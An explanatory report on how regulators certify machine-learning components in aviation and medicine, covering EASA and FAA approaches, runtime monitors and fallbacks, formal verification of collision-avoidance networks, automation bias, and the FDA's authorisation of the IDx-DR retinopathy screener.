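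The committee's summary describes a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified, or incorrect and not qualified. This resembles the ordinary software rule, except that "correct" allows for some errors, because the committee treats safety in machine learning as performance above a threshold. If the requirement is 99% accuracy, a model that is wrong on one picture in 100 is correct. The safety assessment then has to show that the rest of the system can tolerate those errors, which learning assurance alone cannot show.

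### European rules and a late standard

EASA has published its expectations in a series of concept papers, which sort applications by how much the AI does. Level 1 AI assists a person, Level 2 works with a person, and Level 3 is advanced automation, which may operate with nobody present. This scale is separate from the software levels A to E, so a Level 1 assistant could need Level C software if its mistakes could cause enough harm.

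The concept papers are not law. In the second issue, which covers Levels 1 and 2, EASA states that its objectives are not yet definitive guidance. But EASA has already applied them to real projects through special conditions, which are extra requirements for a particular product. EASA initially accepts only models that learned from labelled examples before installation, and only in components below software Levels A and B. An applicant may not assign a lower level to a model just because it is a small part of a larger system.

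On 10 November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, its first proposed rules for AI. EASA wrote them in response to the EU's AI Act, as a general framework that it can extend to other parts of aviation. They cover Levels 1 and 2 and include unsupervised learning, in which a model finds patterns in unlabelled data. Reinforcement learning and generative AI will be covered later, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. Public comments closed in March 2026, but in September EASA had yet to publish its responses (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). It had also yet to publish a second proposal, planned for 2026, that will apply the framework to individual areas of aviation.

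In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of its concept paper and invited comments until 12 August. The draft adds Level 3 AI. It also adds reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts itself to earn more reward, and symbolic AI, which follows explicit logical rules. The draft shows applicants what EASA is considering for these systems but does not give them an approved way to comply.

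The standard meant to support these rules is late. The SAE and EUROCAE committee has been writing it as one document, numbered ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. The August 2025 draft covers only supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and only models that do not change once installed. Developers must first assess the hazards, and they cannot use the standard for a model that would need Level A or B. The first issue also excludes information security and human factors.

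The committee received about 1,800 comments in a vote that ended in April 2025. EUROCAE had aimed to publish at the end of that year, but the committee later moved the date to June 2026. The committee's public page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, now lists ED-324 as a draft due on 31 December 2026, with reports on worked examples and reinforcement learning to follow in mid-2027. As of early December 2026, applicants still have no published standard. EASA had worried in 2025 that the document might not be ready in time for its rulemaking.

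The draft introduces the "machine learning constituent", which groups one or more models with the software that prepares their inputs and processes their outputs. For a landing aid, it might include the model, the program that crops and resizes each picture, and the hardware that runs both. Grouping them makes sense because a cropping fault could ruin the result even if the model is perfect. Existing standards still apply to the aircraft around the constituent and to each piece of software and hardware inside it.

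### The FAA's case-by-case route

Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the European approach as standards first and the American one as applications first. In its 2024 roadmap, the FAA proposes to work within existing aviation rules and to treat models that have finished learning separately from those that continue to learn in service. It wants to start with narrow functions that can do little harm and expand as experience grows. When a project raises an issue that the rules don't cover, the FAA and the applicant agree on a means of compliance and record it in an issue paper.

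An issue paper allows the two sides to discuss a real system instead of every possible system, but other companies may not know what the FAA will expect from them. Bezzecchi and colleagues recommend that regulators publish more detailed papers for common uses. Their employers, Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, would benefit from a single process, but the complaint about cost is plausible because a company that has to prepare two different sets of evidence may decide that a useful safety function isn't worth the expense.

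The FAA's main objection to the draft standard is that it concentrates on how developers build a model, and not enough on the model they end up with. The FAA has described six things it wants applicants to set requirements for and then demonstrate:

- how closely the model's outputs match the expected outputs in the data
- how it behaves inside and outside its operational design domain
- how large its errors are likely to be in use
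- how confident the applicant can be, statistically, in those outputs
- how much an output changes when the input changes slightly
- whether the data covers all valid inputs

EASA asks for much of the same evidence under its objectives for accuracy, generalisation and robustness, and it prefers applicants to rely on the finished model more than on the training software. The disagreement seems to be mostly about emphasis, but that matters if an applicant has followed every step of a process and the regulator still isn't convinced by the result.

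The FAA has a good argument for low-risk functions. By the 3/p rule, 3,000 hours of realistic testing without a failure would support the permitted rate for a minor failure condition, whereas a catastrophic one would take three billion hours. Measurements of the finished model can therefore provide much of the evidence needed at Level D, but Level A would also require some other strong reason for confidence. Conventional software gets part of that confidence from decades of experience with DO-178C. Learning assurance is too new to have a comparable record, so if a standard relied on it for Level A, regulators would have to trust the process before anyone knew how well it worked.

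The FAA and EASA are trying to keep their approaches compatible. Ryan (2026), in *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals*, reports that their leaders will regularly review certification routes and flight-deck automation.

### Two early applications

Collins Aerospace deliberately chose an easy case, a Recommended Cruise Level function that suggests an efficient altitude to the pilot. The function uses a small neural network in place of an algorithm that takes much more computing. The pilot decides whether to follow the advice, and the function is Level D.

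Collins first gave the FAA a paper on the network's design, intended conditions, data, training and test results. The FAA and Collins then agreed on a means of compliance and recorded it in an approved issue paper, which applies to several of the FAA's technical standards for equipment. The network received no concessions for being only one part of a larger program.

Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, conclude that companies can certify new machine-learning methods under existing rules if they supply enough evidence. The case supports a narrower conclusion, because an issue paper establishes how an applicant may show compliance, and the equipment still needs its own approval. The function also avoids some of the hardest problems, since a conventional algorithm can calculate the same kind of recommendation and give engineers correct answers to test against. The developer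 of a landing camera, by contrast, needs labelled pictures of every relevant kind of weather.

PilotEye, a traffic detector that Daedalean developed with the US avionics company Avidyne, is more ambitious. It uses a camera on the aircraft to look for hazards such as birds, parachutes and gliders, including gliders that don't broadcast their position, and warns the pilot. The application, made in December 2021, is for Level C, and the expected approval date has slipped several times since. The FAA and EASA are reviewing the product at the same time so that each can follow the other's progress.

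PilotEye had passed two of four audits by 2025, and the third was due to start that summer, according to *Daedalean PilotEye*, a report from AOPA, the US association of aircraft owners and pilots. The four audits usually cover planning, development, verification and final review, in that order. If PilotEye followed this order, its developer had shown that it had a sound plan and was following it, but had not yet completed the audit that examines the test evidence. AOPA also reported that no safety-critical AI had yet been certified for civil aviation.

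Daedalean's chief executive, Bas Gouverneur, told AOPA that the network does not learn in flight and always gives the same output for the same input. Engineers can therefore reproduce a fault and know that the model they tested is the one in the aircraft. This doesn't make the system always predictable, as AOPA calls it, because a camera never takes exactly the same picture twice, and nobody can work out from the weights alone how the network will respond to a picture it hasn't seen. Daedalean acknowledges that the system performs worse as visibility falls, and is working on sensors that don't depend on visibility, such as infrared cameras.

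In August 2025, the Dutch drone maker Destinus announced that it would acquire Daedalean and use its technology in unmanned aircraft. PilotEye supplements a pilot's own lookout and other traffic systems, so if it misses a glider, the pilot has other ways to spot it. On an aircraft with no pilot, the same detector might be the only means of spotting a glider that broadcasts nothing, and a miss could lead directly to a collision. The developer would therefore have to reassess the hazard and might need a higher software level, even if the network were identical.

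### What has no route yet

The limits in Europe and in the draft standard leave most of the more ambitious uses of AI without an established way to comply.

| Kind of system | EASA's position | Draft ARP6983/ED-324 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed model, supervised learning, Level C or D | Proposed rules, with special conditions in the meantime | Covered |
| Fixed model, supervised learning, Level A or B | Not accepted at first | Excluded |
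| Reinforcement learning | In the proposed guidance of June 2026 | Planned for the second issue |
| Model that learns in service | Not accepted at first | Excluded |
| Generative model | Left for later rules | Excluded |

If the landing classifier described earlier were the only guidance to the runway, it would be in the second row. It could reach the first only if its designers gave it a smaller role, such as cross-checking an approved landing system. Much of the work of getting a model approved may be this kind of redesign. A company can lower the required software level by designing the system so that a wrong answer does less harm. But the design has to limit harm in practice, and Boeing's assumption about how pilots would respond to MCAS proved wrong.

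Models that learn in service are difficult to certify because every change to the weights produces an untested model. According to The Air Current's glossary, the first certification efforts concern "frozen" models, whose weights don't change in service.

Generative models, such as the ones behind chatbots, make it harder to produce the evidence that both regulators want, which depends on comparing outputs with correct answers across a defined range of inputs. If a pilot can type any question, it's hard to define that range or collect data that covers it. Many questions also have several acceptable answers, and a reply can be mostly right but leave out the most important fact. A developer could narrow the task until it has checkable answers, for example by having the model choose one of ten standard checklists, but it would then lose much of what makes these models attractive.

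Companies are nevertheless showing AI for the cockpit. At a conference in September 2026, EASA presented ten finalists from 50 submissions to a competition. One finalist was a system that helps crews organise information and compare options. Its maker says the pilot still makes the decisions. Attendees voted for the winners. The vote plays no part in an approval, though it may be a fair test of whether a product looks useful.

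### Making a safety argument for Level A

The FAA has paid for research into the harder cases. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) reports on a 2021–2024 project that assessed existing testing and verification methods, as well as ways of supervising AI during flight. It recommends new standards and certification processes specifically for AI. The FAA's own roadmap, however, would add new methods only where the existing ones clearly don't work.

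A July 2026 report goes further into detail. Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, worked mainly at GE Aerospace and tried out an approach called overarching properties, which the FAA and NASA are considering as an alternative means of compliance. Instead of completing a fixed list of objectives, the developer argues that the product has three properties:

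- Intent: the written description of what the product should do is correct and complete, compared with what people actually want from it.
- Correctness: the product does what the description says under foreseeable operating conditions.
- Innocuity: anything in the product that the description doesn't call for has no unacceptable effect.

Paul and colleagues applied this to an imaginary system that steers an aircraft along the centre of the runway after touchdown. Three cameras each feed a neural network, which estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its angle. The flight management system combines the three results and instructs the autopilot. A failure could be catastrophic, so the system would need Level A.

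Innocuity was the hardest property to argue. In conventional software, a reviewer can look for code that doesn't trace to any requirement, but a neural network has no separate parts to examine in this way. Paul and colleagues instead require the developer to list every way the network's behaviour could contribute to an unacceptable outcome, and to address each one with a requirement on the network or on the equipment that receives its output.

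They count an ordinary wrong answer as one of these failure conditions, even if the network is working as well as expected. A filter in front of the network can reject pictures unlike those it was trained on, but it can't catch a mistake on a picture that looks normal. So they require the flight management system to announce a failure if all three networks disagree for ten cycles in a row. This check would not detect an error if all three networks agreed on a wrong position.

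The argument also depends on the list being complete, and Paul and colleagues acknowledge that this is hard to prove for a system operating in the real world. For example, they require the training data to include all known variations in the input, apart from deliberate attacks, that could affect the output. A developer could fully meet this requirement and still miss a variation that nobody had thought of.

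Paul and colleagues used the small network described at the start of this section, which other researchers had published. It learned from about 179,000 flight-simulator pictures of a single runway, taken from a camera on the right wing of one type of aircraft. On about 26,000 test pictures, its average squared error was four to six times larger at night than in the daytime conditions. Nobody could certify this network for three cameras on a real aircraft, and Paul and colleagues don't suggest doing so. They were testing the structure of the argument, and they leave a future applicant to supply the evidence. Their report is not FAA policy.

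This flexibility could help a developer whose technology doesn't fit DO-178C, but it also gives the regulator more to judge. An examiner with a fixed list can check whether the applicant has met each objective. If the applicant submits a custom argument instead, the examiner must also decide whether its premises are strong enough and whether one is missing. The FAA would need a way to treat applicants consistently if they offered different arguments for similar products.

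Paul and colleagues end with questions they could not answer. One is how to estimate the probability that a neural network will fail, as engineers already do for conventional sensors. Safety engineers need this probability to calculate how often the three networks together could send an aircraft off the runway. Others are how to test whether a set of pictures represents all the conditions an aircraft will meet, and how to detect in flight that the network has gone wrong.

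## Can the surrounding system make up for an unreliable AI component?

Paul and colleagues left open how an aircraft could detect in flight that one of its neural networks had gone wrong. If it could, the network might not need to be extremely reliable, because a simpler system could take over. This approach, called runtime assurance, can make a mediocre AI component much safer, provided a safe alternative exists and the conditions that make the AI fail don't also make its monitor fail.

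### Monitor, switch and fallback

*GURU* (2026), a design for AI agents in mission-critical operations, traces the idea to the Simplex architecture, which Sha described in 2001. A complex component that nobody has fully verified does most of the work, and a simpler, verified one stands ready. Brat and Pai (2023), in *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products*, a NASA report, divide such a system into four parts around the AI:

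1. An input check makes sure that the monitor and the fallback receive data they can trust.
2. A runtime monitor watches the AI's inputs, its outputs or its internal operation for signs of danger.
3. If the monitor finds a problem, a switch disconnects the AI and connects the fallback.
4. The fallback keeps the aircraft safe, though it may do less than the AI did.

One of the best-known examples of run time assurance, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), supervises human pilots. In May 2016, a student flying an F-16 passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor was still shouting over the radio when Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) use the incident to introduce the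 method in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*.

Auto GCAS only had to predict whether the aircraft would hit the ground, not work out why the pilot had stopped flying. A monitor for a neural network can be simple for the same reason. Hobbs and colleagues point out that checking the monitor doesn't get harder as the network grows, and that engineers don't have to repeat the check after each retraining.

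### Acting in time

A vehicle can be undamaged and already beyond saving, like a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. The monitor therefore has to act while the fallback can still work. For a vehicle that can stop, the distance it needs is:

distance = v × t + v² / (2a)

Here v is the speed, t is the time needed to detect the problem and apply the brakes, and a is the deceleration. Suppose an aircraft taxis at 20 knots, the system takes one second to react, and the brakes slow the aircraft by two metres per second every second. The aircraft would need about 37 metres to stop, so a warning at 30 metres would come too late.

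Engineers can calculate the safe combinations of speed and position in advance, or the monitor can repeatedly simulate the fallback from the aircraft's current position. Simulation suits complicated aircraft better, but its predictions become less accurate further into the future.

Auto GCAS uses simulation and waits almost until the last moment to start an automatic recovery. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various angles and pulled up when they felt they had to. The designers concluded from this that an alert pilot would not find an automatic recovery annoying if it started with less than 1.5 seconds to spare.

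The fallback also needs a safe state to bring the vehicle to. A ground vehicle can stop, an aeroplane at altitude can circle, and a spacecraft can enter a safe orbit. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) emphasises that a fallback does not have to match the AI's abilities. That is a great advantage if the vehicle can safely abandon its task, but some functions have to continue.

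The runway system designed by Paul and colleagues is one of these. They rate both wrong steering and loss of steering after touchdown as catastrophic, so disconnecting the networks would only replace one catastrophic failure with another. The fallback would have to steer the aircraft itself and would need Level A assurance. If a conventional system could do this wherever the AI could, the AI would add little. If it could do so only at airports with suitable radio equipment, the aircraft would have to be limited to those airports, and the AI would lose much of its appeal.

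### How much a monitor helps

Suppose an AI component fails dangerously once in 1,000 hours, and a monitor misses 1% of these failures. If the misses are independent of what caused the failure, and the fallback always works, a dangerous failure gets through once in 100,000 hours.

Now suppose that the monitor can't detect 10% of the failures because they have a cause that also affects the monitor. For example, the AI and the monitor might use the same camera, and low sun might dazzle it. The monitor still misses 1% of the rest:

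dangerous failures per hour = (1 / 1,000) × (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.01) ≈ 1 / 9,200

| Failures the monitor cannot detect | Share it misses of the rest | Dangerous failures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | Once in 100,000 hours |
| 1% | 1% | Once in 50,000 hours |
| 10% | 1% | Once in 9,200 hours |
| 10% | None | Once in 10,000 hours |

If the monitor shares a weakness with the AI, making the monitor perfect at everything else barely helps. Separately written programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs, so engineers can't assume that a separately built monitor will fail independently of the AI. Brat and Pai recommend that nothing that makes the AI fail should also disable the monitor or the fallback.

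The 1% miss rate needs evidence too. By the 3/p rule, the developer would have to test the monitor on 300 independent AI failures, and it would have to catch them all. If the AI fails once in 1,000 hours, collecting 300 natural failures would take about 300,000 hours. Developers can create failures instead. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes a collision avoidance demonstration in which Collins Aerospace included an intentionally defective neural network. But engineers can only create the kinds of failure they have thought of, and the monitor probably handles those best.

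A more sensitive monitor misses fewer failures but raises more false alarms. Suppose it checks the AI ten times a second and raises a false alarm once in a million checks. At 36,000 checks an hour, that is a false alarm about every 28 hours, or 36 for each real failure. If one unnecessary switch in 1,000 leads to a dangerous event, false alarms will cause one about every 28,000 hours. Missed failures cause one every 100,000 hours, so false alarms are the more frequent cause, but the system is still far safer than it would be with no monitor.

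False alarms can also lead people to disable the monitor. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots turn Auto GCAS off. Its designers ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions in its requirements. This order makes sense because the system can't prevent collisions if pilots have switched it off. A lift door can be much more cautious, because people can usually take the stairs.

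Specialists disagree about how much assurance the AI still needs. According to Brat and Pai, ASTM International's *ASTM F3269 21*, an industry standard for runtime assurance, supports using functions that have not gone through traditional development assurance, although it warns against using a monitor to excuse poor design. Brat and Pai would keep the usual obligations. Their position is stronger, at least when failures are serious, because if the AI fails ten times as often, ten times as many failures reach the aircraft, however good the monitor is.

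### Two networks that check each other

A monitor can compare the outputs of two AI components when nobody can write a simple test for a wrong answer. *Runway Sign Classifier*, by Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, describes a system that uses this design to aim for Level C. The system reads airport signs through a camera on a taxiing aircraft. It could warn the crew or brake automatically if the aircraft were about to pass a holding-position sign without the controller's permission. An earlier version, designed for Level D, used a single network and only gave pilots information.

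The two networks are deliberately different. One uses a fast, single-stage design with 19 layers, and the other uses a two-stage design with 50. Different people developed them in different programming languages and trained them on pictures from different flight simulators. The requirements also call for different computer hardware.

Each network names a sign and draws a box around it. The monitor accepts the first network's answer only if both give the same name and their boxes overlap enough. Overlap is the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover. The developers set the minimum at 0.32 to keep the system available more than 95% of the time. This is a loose test of position, since two boxes of the same size still pass, with a score of 0.33, when one is shifted sideways by half its width.

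Dmitriev and colleagues argue that each network then needs only Level D, because when one makes a mistake, its output will normally differ from the other's. They examined 23 objectives that Level C adds or makes stricter. They met 14 directly and tested another four on the networks instead of on the final aircraft software. They justified the remaining five by pointing to the two networks and the monitor. These five include tracing the design to its requirements and measuring test coverage, which neural networks generally can't satisfy.

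Regulators might not accept this argument. EASA won't lower a model's level just because it is part of a larger system, so an applicant would have to show that the second network provides protection. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024) lists the evidence a trained component needs, but doesn't say how much is enough or how to adjust the level of criticality.

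The most important missing figure is how often both networks give the same wrong answer. Using different simulators makes this less likely, but both sets of pictures cover the same three airports and list of weather conditions. If snow hides half of a sign in a way that neither simulator reproduces, both networks could misread it. The 95% figure measures only how often the system gives an answer, right or wrong.

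The distances are also a problem for automatic braking. The pictures were taken 10 to 16 metres from the signs, while the aircraft in the earlier example needs 37 metres to stop from 20 knots. With the same brakes and reaction time, it could stop within 16 metres only if it were taxiing at about 12 knots or less. The design may work at longer range, but the developers would need new pictures to show that it does.

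### Proving what a network will do

For some small networks, engineers can prove what the output will be for every input in a range. Much of this work is on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system gets its advice, such as "weak left" or "clear of conflict", from a table too large for many aircraft computers, so researchers trained 45 small networks to imitate the table.

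Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) tested these networks with a program called Reluplex. Each network has 300 neurons, and each neuron passes on its total if it is positive or replaces it with zero if it is negative. Knowing which of the two every neuron does reduces the network to linear equations. There are 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations, far too many to check one by one, but Reluplex can rule out large groups of them together. It either proves that no input in the range breaks a stated rule or finds an input that does.

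The researchers wrote ten rules. Under one, the network must not report "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead, between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away, and flying fast towards the aircraft. Reluplex proved that all 42 networks to which this rule applied obey it. Under another, if an intruder is far above or below the aircraft and the previous advice was "weak left", the network should either repeat that advice or report "clear of conflict". Reluplex found an input for which the network did neither. Simulations had already shown that the network disagreed with the table here, and Reluplex's result confirmed it. Some other checks ran out of time.

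Cofer reports a similar mix of results for a different collision-avoidance network, from Boeing. A successor to Reluplex showed that the aircraft always turned away from a dangerously close intruder flying in the same direction, but sometimes failed to turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance.

These proofs cover every input in a range, which sampling cannot do. But they cover only the rules that someone thought to write, and the computing time can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Rules about distances and angles, such as "the intruder is 1,500 feet ahead" for ACAS Xu, are also much easier to write than rules about pictures, because no one has an exact definition of every picture that shows a runway.

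Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, take another approach, which is to let the network make mistakes and store the corrections. They used simplified, open-source versions of the horizontal and vertical collision-avoidance systems. The method has four steps:

1. Train the networks on every entry in the original table.
2. Run them on every entry and compare their advice with the table's.
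3. Save the correct advice for each entry they get wrong in a smaller table, the safety net.
4. In flight, look in the safety net first, and use the network only if the situation is not there.

The developers can train and test the networks on the same data, which would normally invalidate the test, because they want the networks to memorise the table. The combined system then agrees with the table on every entry.

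| | Horizontal system | Vertical system |
|---|---|---|
| Entries in the original table | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Entries the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Corrections stored | About 7,500 | About 810,000 |
| Combined size (1 MiB is about a million bytes) | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

Christensen and colleagues compare these sizes with the 4,096 MiB or more that the full ACAS X table needs, but their simplified tables are much smaller. A plain list with one byte of advice per entry would take about 2 MiB for the horizontal system and 35 MiB for the vertical one. In both cases, that is less than the networks and safety net take together. The researchers expect better storage to shrink the vertical system to about 20 MiB, and they acknowledge that a version for the full ACAS X system would be considerably larger. The study therefore shows that the method can guarantee agreement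 with a table, but not yet that it saves much memory.

The guarantee also covers only the points listed in the table. In flight, the system rounds the actual situation to the nearest listed point, and the advice for that point may not suit a situation halfway between two points. An earlier version of the method covered continuous ranges, but only for fixed speeds and a single moment in the encounter. In both versions, any mistake in the original table remains.

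The method therefore needs a complete table of correct answers that is small enough to check, and a landing camera has no such table. Even the small runway network that Paul and colleagues used takes 128 brightness values as input. If each value has 256 possible levels, there are about 10³⁰⁸ possible pictures.

The ordinary software around a model is getting easier to prove correct, because AI models can now write many of the machine-checkable proofs. Such proofs can show, for example, that a program can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Experts once needed about 20 person-years to verify the seL4 operating-system kernel.

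This should help runtime assurance, because the monitor, the switch and often the fallback are ordinary software. But the proofs don't cover what a model has learned, and a monitor's code could be provably correct while its alarm threshold is wrong.

### A person as the monitor

Many AI products have no automatic fallback and rely on a person to notice mistakes. People can recognise faults that no engineer anticipated, but they also tend to accept an automated system's output, or to stop checking for problems when it raises no alarm. Psychologists call this automation bias.

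In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) measured how well people catch an automated aid's errors. Students monitored gauges in a simulated flight task, some with an aid and some without. When the aid failed to point out an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When the aid gave wrong advice, students followed it about 65% of the time, although the gauges contradicted it.

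Professional pilots made similar mistakes in *Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998). In a simulator, 21 pilots received a false message that an engine was on fire, while the engine's other instruments looked normal. All 21 shut the engine down. Afterwards, about two-thirds remembered seeing at least one other sign of fire that had not been there.

In medicine, expertise gives some protection against AI errors, but not enough to rely on. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, some of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong.

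| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was correct | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Some of these scans may have been hard to read even without a misleading suggestion, so automation bias may not explain the whole gap. Still, a hospital would be far too optimistic if it expected its most experienced readers to catch nearly all of the AI's mistakes. A monitor that missed 54% of failures would only reduce the failure rate from once in 1,000 hours to about once in 1,850 hours.

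People also find it hard to keep watching for something that rarely happens. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, had volunteers supervise an automated engine monitor while they did other flight tasks. The volunteers caught about a third of the monitor's failures when its reliability stayed constant and about four-fifths when it varied. People may therefore supervise a better AI less well, because it gives them fewer reasons to stay alert. The product can still become safer overall, but a developer can't assume that people will catch the same share of mistakes after the AI improves.

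A developer that relies on a person to catch the AI's mistakes can't show that this works by testing the AI alone. It would need to test typical users with the AI, at their normal workload and with mistakes about as rare as in actual use, and count how many of the mistakes they catch in time. If the AI makes one mistake in 1,000 cases, a test with 300 natural mistakes would take about 300,000 cases. Adding mistakes deliberately would shorten the test but could make the users more alert than they would be at work.

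The design of the job can help make up for an unreliable AI component. A hospital could have radiologists record their own opinion before they see the software's, so that the software can't influence their first reading. But they would then spend as long on each scan as before, and the hospital would save little of the time it might have hoped to.

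## What must a medical AI device show before it is sold?

A hospital saves time with AI only if its staff can trust the software with some of the work, so the hospital needs to know beforehand how often the software is wrong. In the United States, the maker usually has to give the FDA evidence about this before selling the device. The amount of evidence required depends on the device's risk and on whether a similar device is already on the market.

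### Three routes to the US market

US law sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Makers of devices in every class must follow general controls, such as registering the device and reporting serious injuries. For most Class II devices, the FDA adds special controls, which are requirements specific to one type of device. Class III covers devices that need more than these controls, including many that keep patients alive.

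| Route | When a maker uses it | What the maker has to show | AI devices, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | A similar device is already on the market | Substantial equivalence to that device | 1,553 (96.2%) |
| De Novo | The device is a new type with low or moderate risk | General and special controls give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness | 40 (2.5%) |
| Premarket approval | The device is in Class III | Reasonable assurance for the device itself, usually from clinical trials | 21 (1.3%) |

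IntuitionLabs, a consultancy, counted the devices on the FDA's public list by route. Its *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026) reports that authorisations rose from 226 in 2023 to 335 in 2025. The true totals are probably higher, because the FDA finds AI devices mainly by searching public summaries for AI terms. The FDA's web page for the list, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, states that the list is not comprehensive.

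Under the 510(k) route, the maker compares the new device with a predicate, which is a device already legally on the market, and so may not need a clinical trial. The FDA usually decides within 90 days of review, although AI devices cleared in 2025 took a median of 142 days from submission to clearance.

A De Novo applicant has no predicate. If the FDA grants the request, it creates a new device type and writes special controls for it. Other makers can then use the first device as their predicate, so one De Novo decision can affect what evidence later products need.

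Premarket approval does not involve comparing the device with a predicate. The first AI device on the FDA's list, PAPNET, took this route in 1995. It rechecked Pap smears, which test for cervical cancer.

### The European route

In the European Union, makers of most diagnostic software pay a notified body, an organisation designated by a national authority, to examine their technical documents, quality system and clinical evidence. If the notified body issues a certificate, the maker can add the CE mark and sell the device throughout the EU without approval from a central agency. The clinical evidence may come from the maker's own trials, published studies or data on an equivalent device. Outsiders can seldom check the notified body's judgement, because EU law requires a public summary of the clinical evidence only for implants and Class III devices.

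European certification can allow a device to work with considerable autonomy. According to *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports* (Blake, 2026), the company Vara obtained a CE certificate in September 2026 for software that can report normal breast screens in 32 European countries without a radiologist's review. The most important figure for such a product is how many of the screens it calls normal contain cancer, since no radiologist will look at them.

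### The IDx-DR trial

Diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina's blood vessels caused by diabetes, is the main cause of blindness among working-age adults in the United States. Doctors can treat it best if they find it early. IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, checks for the disease at an ordinary doctor's office by analysing photographs of the retina. If it detects more than mild disease, the clinic refers the patient to an eye specialist. In April 2018, IDx-DR became the first AI system in any field of medicine that the FDA authorised to make a diagnosis without a clinician also interpreting the image.

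Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) report the trial behind that decision in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*. They set two goals in advance, after discussions with the FDA. Sensitivity, the share of patients with the disease whom the system identifies, had to be at least 85%. Specificity, the share of patients without the disease whom the system clears, had to be at least 82.5%.

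From January to July 2017, ten primary-care clinics enrolled 900 adults who had diabetes but no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. Clinic staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures for the AI after four hours of training. Expert photographers then took wider, three-dimensional pictures of the same eyes. Three readers at a specialist centre in Wisconsin graded these without seeing the AI's results, and their majority grade counted as the correct answer. IDx paid for the trial, but an outside company locked the software beforehand and kept IDx away from it until the data were final.

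Of the 900 patients, 892 completed the procedures. Of these, 40 had no complete expert grading, and the software rejected the photographs of 33 more as too poor to use, leaving 819 patients.

| | Disease present | Disease absent |
|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR detected disease | 173 | 65 |
| IDx-DR did not detect disease | 25 | 556 |
| Total | 198 | 621 |

sensitivity = 173 / 198 = 87.4%

specificity = 556 / 621 = 89.5%

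A simple formula gives an approximate 95% confidence interval for a proportion p measured on n patients:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

The interval is 82.7% to 92.0% for sensitivity and 87.1% to 91.9% for specificity. Abràmoff and colleagues' headline figures, 87.2% and 90.7%, differ slightly because they come from a statistical model. The model corrects the specificity for the extra patients with high blood sugar whom the clinics recruited to find enough cases of the disease.

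The measured sensitivity was above the 85% goal, but its confidence interval extended below 85%. A system with a true sensitivity of exactly 85% would do at least this well about one time in five, and five more missed patients would have put the result just under the goal. The formal statistical test was easier to pass because the results only had to rule out a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%, which they did comfortably.

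Ten of the 33 patients with unusable photographs had the disease. Under the instructions, clinics should retest such patients or refer them to a specialist. If the clinics referred all ten, 183 of the 208 patients with the disease (88%) would reach a specialist. Giving no result is therefore fairly safe here, though some patients make an unnecessary visit.

An almost identical version of the system had reached 97% sensitivity in a laboratory test. In the clinics, the system missed about four times as large a share of cases. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop in sensitivity to three differences. The expert photographs covered more than twice as much of the retina as those the software analyzed, newly trained staff took poorer pictures than specialists would have, and the trial enrolled patients less selectively.

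### Why one missed case in eight was acceptable

In its decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, the FDA weighs these misses against the benefit of finding the disease earlier in other patients. It notes that retinopathy usually progresses slowly, so a later test gives another chance to detect it. Clinics should still advise patients to see an eye specialist, who may find what the software missed. A false alarm leads only to an eye examination, which people with diabetes should have every year anyway.

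The software was also better at finding severe disease. It detected 37 of the 38 patients whose photographs showed sight-threatening disease. A more sensitive scan of the retina's thickness raised the number of patients with such disease to 51, and the software had missed four of them.

If IDx-DR misses a case, an immediate second test will probably miss it too. In a separate study, 24 patients each went through the whole procedure ten times, with different operators and cameras. For 23 of them, every usable set of photographs gave the same result. A test a year later is more useful, mainly because the disease may have become easier to see.

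The strongest reason to accept the misses is that many patients would otherwise have no eye examination. Abràmoff and colleagues report that fewer than half of people with diabetes keep to the recommended schedule. Specialists who look into the eye with a hand-held lens also miss many cases. In three earlier studies, they found only 33%, 34% and 73% of the cases identified by the same grading standard. For 1,000 people who have the disease, the results might be:

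| How they are examined | Cases found |
|---|---|
| Half see a specialist who finds 33% | 165 |
| Half see a specialist who finds 73% | 365 |
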